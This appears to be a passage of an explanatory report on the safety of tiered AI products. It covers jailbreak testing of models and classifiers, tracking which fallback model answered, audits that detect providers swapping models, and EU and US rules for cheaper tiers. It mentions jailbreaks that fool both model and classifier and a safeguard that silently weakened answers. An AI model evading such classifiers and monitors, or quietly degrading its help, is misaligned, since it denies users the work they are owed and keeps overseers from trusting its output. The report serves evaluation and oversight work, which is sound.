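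Multiplying two failure rates would reduce testing even further, but it is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of harmful prompts, and a classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful answers. The provider could show each of these with about 300 clean trials, and if the failures were independent, the combined rate would be below 1 in 10,000. But a well-disguised jailbreak may fool both the model and the classifier. If the classifier missed every harmful answer that the model gave, the combined rate could be as high as 1%, a hundred times that limit. To rule this out, the provider would have to run the classifier on about 300 harmful answers that the model actually gave. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting those answers would take about 30,000 prompts.

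One set of classifier test results can cover every tier only if the classifier reads just the request and every tier uses the same version and threshold. Other classifiers need to be tested on each model.

Sampling the whole product does not replace testing each tier. If a provider sends 30,000 harmful prompts through its router and sees no failures, it has good evidence that the average failure rate is low. But a tier that answered 1% of those prompts was tested only 300 times, so its failure rate could be as high as 1%.

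### Recording which model answered

An evaluator can test a configuration only if the records show which model produced each answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) evaluation software, records this for Anthropic's fallbacks. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, it stores both the model the tester requested and the one that answered. It also counts the fallbacks in each test item, including those from subagents and from the model that grades the answers, since a grader can trigger a classifier too.

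The fallback count matters most for agents, because a fallback usually carries over to later requests in the conversation. If a classifier stops the flagship once, at step 3 of a 50-step task, the second model may do almost all the work. Inspect also counts these later steps as fallbacks.

Without such records, a score can be misleading. Suppose an evaluator gives a flagship 100 hacking tasks. A classifier stops the flagship on 60, and the flagship solves 36 of the other 40. The fallback model takes over the 60 stopped tasks and solves 30.

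| How the evaluator scores the test | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback off, refusals count as failures | 36% | Help available from the flagship with its classifier on |
| Fallback on, all answers credited to the flagship | 66% | Help available from the whole product |
| Only the tasks that the flagship answered | 90% | The flagship's skill on tasks that the classifier let through |

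None of these scores measures the flagship's ability on all 100 tasks, which could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. To measure that ability, the evaluator would have to switch the classifier off. By default, Inspect usually scores a refusal as zero, and UK AISI warns that this looks the same as a real failure at the task. Evaluators can have Inspect raise an error for each refusal instead.

If a safety test attributes harmful answers to the wrong model, the developer can end up fixing the wrong one. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful prompts, the classifier diverts 900 to the fallback model, which gives 45 harmful answers, and the flagship gives one harmful answer to the remaining 100. The product's failure rate is 4.6%. If the evaluator attributes every failure to the flagship, the developer may spend months retraining a model that caused one of the 46. If the evaluator turns fallback off, the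 test misses the fallback model's 45 failures.

The records have gaps. Inspect's fallback option works only through Anthropic's API, not through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. UK AISI also reports that when a second model answers, the API does not return the category of the original refusal, although Anthropic's guide describes a marker that includes it. The software can record only the switches that a provider reveals, so it would not have recorded Fable's original safeguard against helping AI developers, which weakened answers without notice.

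### Checking whether an API serves the advertised model

Researchers have developed tests for cases where a provider's account of which model it is serving may be wrong. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines the problem. A provider advertises one model but, deliberately or by accident, answers with another, such as an 8B model in place of a 70B model from the same family. The auditor sees the answers, and sometimes the probabilities of the words in them, and must decide whether they came from the advertised model. A good test rarely flags a provider that is serving the advertised model and rarely misses a substitution.

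*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers open models, which an auditor can run independently for comparison. Such a test ranks an API's answer among answers from the genuine model, using a numerical score. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the positions should be evenly spread. The paper's test can detect an API that secretly serves a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, and does so more reliably as the copy's share of the answers grows. It uses ordinary-looking prompts because a dishonest provider could recognize unusual audit questions and send only those to the genuine model.

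Honest providers also differ, for example in how randomly their systems choose each word. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, the setting that controls this randomness. The study collected 143,955 responses. It tested 26 honest services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter, which connects users to many providers, and then tested cases in which other models supplied some of the answers.

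When 10% of the answers were substituted, the method detected the problem at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. At those rates, an auditor checking 100 services, five of which substitute models, would detect three or four of the five and wrongly flag six or seven honest ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof of substitution.

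These audits have limited use for tiered products. Outsiders have no genuine copy of a closed model like GPT-6 Luna to compare with. A provider that switches models on less than 10% of requests, or only on certain subjects, would be harder to catch. The audits also test whether a provider serves the model it advertises, but a provider that sells a product simply as "GPT-6" has made no precise claim to check. Even if an audit confirms that an API serves the advertised model, that model may still be unsafe.

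### What the EU's code requires of smaller models

The code's safety chapter applies to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code reduces a developer's duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment, or that was on the market before the code came out. For each type of risk, the new model has to meet three conditions:

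1. The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of relevant abilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The developer knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that is likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent outsiders before or after release, and the developer does not have to publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the code requires for its most capable models. The developer still has to justify the status in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another or apply the full rules.

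A cheap tier will usually meet the condition on test scores because it is less capable. Weak safeguards may disqualify it under the last condition, but that condition covers only differences that the developer knows about or has good reason to suspect. A developer that never tests its small model against jailbreaks could therefore find the condition easier to meet than one that does. OpenAI has published results showing that GPT-6 Luna is much less resistant to biology jailbreaks than Astra. To claim the status for Luna with Astra as the reference, OpenAI would have to argue that Luna's lower ability makes up for this.

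The code also focuses outside evaluation on the flagship. Developers must give independent evaluators access to the most capable version of a model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, but this requirement doesn't cover a smaller version that answers most users. The code's general definition of "model" includes widely used versions, which gives regulators some basis for asking about them, but it leaves unclear whether Luna and Astra are versions of one model or two separate models.

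The rules on changes are stronger. A developer must update its report if it has good reason to think its safety case no longer holds, and must finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that has this effect. The examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and new uses in other systems, but not cost-cutting changes like quantization. The general rule would still cover a cost-cutting change that seriously weakened refusals.

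### What the American state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes any later training that the developer applies to an existing model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The wording is nearly identical in the New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) and in the engrossed Illinois bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

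This definition leaves out many cheap tiers. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of the threshold. Coverage also depends on how the cheap tier is made. A pruned copy of a flagship probably remains covered, since the flagship's training counts toward its total. A new small model distilled from the flagship has its own training run, and the laws do not mention the flagship's training in that case.

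The New York State Senate's original text for the state's frontier AI law would have covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text has no distillation clause. It lets the state's new AI office consider further reporting requirements, but the law applies only to frontier models.

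Large developers must publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified version of a covered model. They decide what counts as substantial and must explain in the framework how they decide. None of the three laws requires separate results for each serving configuration, and all three define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A cheaper model that helps with fraud, handles a conversation about self-harm badly, or follows a prompt injection and forwards someone's email would rarely cause harm near that level.

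Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent company, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls one of the law's distinctive features. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor checks whether a large developer complies with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. An audit could therefore reveal that a developer skipped tests it had committed to run on its cheap tier, but only if the framework covers that tier.

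Of the three laws, only California's will be in force in December 2026. ZwillGen reports that it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois' takes effect the same day, but many of its main duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The laws may cover more tiers over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislature found that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further laws. For now, California only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models.

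### Comparing practical remedies

Providers do not have to wait for new laws. Four measures would help, at very different costs:

| Measure | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Common minimum standard for all tiers | Full tests of every tier, and retraining of those that fall short | Harms that the standard does not name; people who combine models |
| Testing the weakest tier first | A short comparison of all tiers | Weaknesses that the comparison did not look for |
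| Pinned versions, which stay the same until the customer chooses to change | Running old models for longer | Flaws that come to light after the version is fixed |
| Disclosure of the model that answered | Very little | The model's actual safety |

A common minimum standard protects users most, because it limits the risk whichever model answers. It is also the most expensive option. A provider could meet it by making its small models refuse too much, so the standard also needs a limit on over-refusal. It makes most sense for harms that require no expertise.

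A provider could check such a standard with fewer trials by testing the weakest tier first. It could give 300 difficult jailbreaks to each of the 24 configurations, for 7,200 trials in total, and then run the full 30,000 on the worst. The prompts have to be difficult because a configuration that fails once in 10,000 ordinary harmful prompts would pass all 300 about 97% of the time. The weakest tier also depends on the type of harm. Of the GPT-6 models, Luna was the least resistant to biology jailbreaks and Sol to cybersecurity jailbreaks. Testing the worst tier first would reveal a failure early, and a pass would give the provider some reason to trust the other tiers.

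Pinned versions keep test results from going out of date, which matters most to businesses that test a model themselves before adopting it. Pinning only the weights is not enough, because the provider could still change the precision or the number of experts. Freezing the guardrails too would keep the results valid, but it would leave customers exposed to jailbreaks discovered afterward. A sensible pin would freeze everything except the guardrails, and the provider would announce each guardrail update and test it on the pinned version. Even then, answers to the same request can vary with the load on the server.

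The other measures depend on disclosure, although disclosure makes no answer safer by itself and may help attackers recognize when they have reached a weaker model. Unless the provider records what produced each answer, a customer cannot confirm that a pin is working, and an investigator cannot trace a harmful answer to the tier that produced it. The record should identify the whole serving configuration, not just the model's name. A provider that does not want to publish its guardrail settings could attach a code to each answer and give auditors the key.
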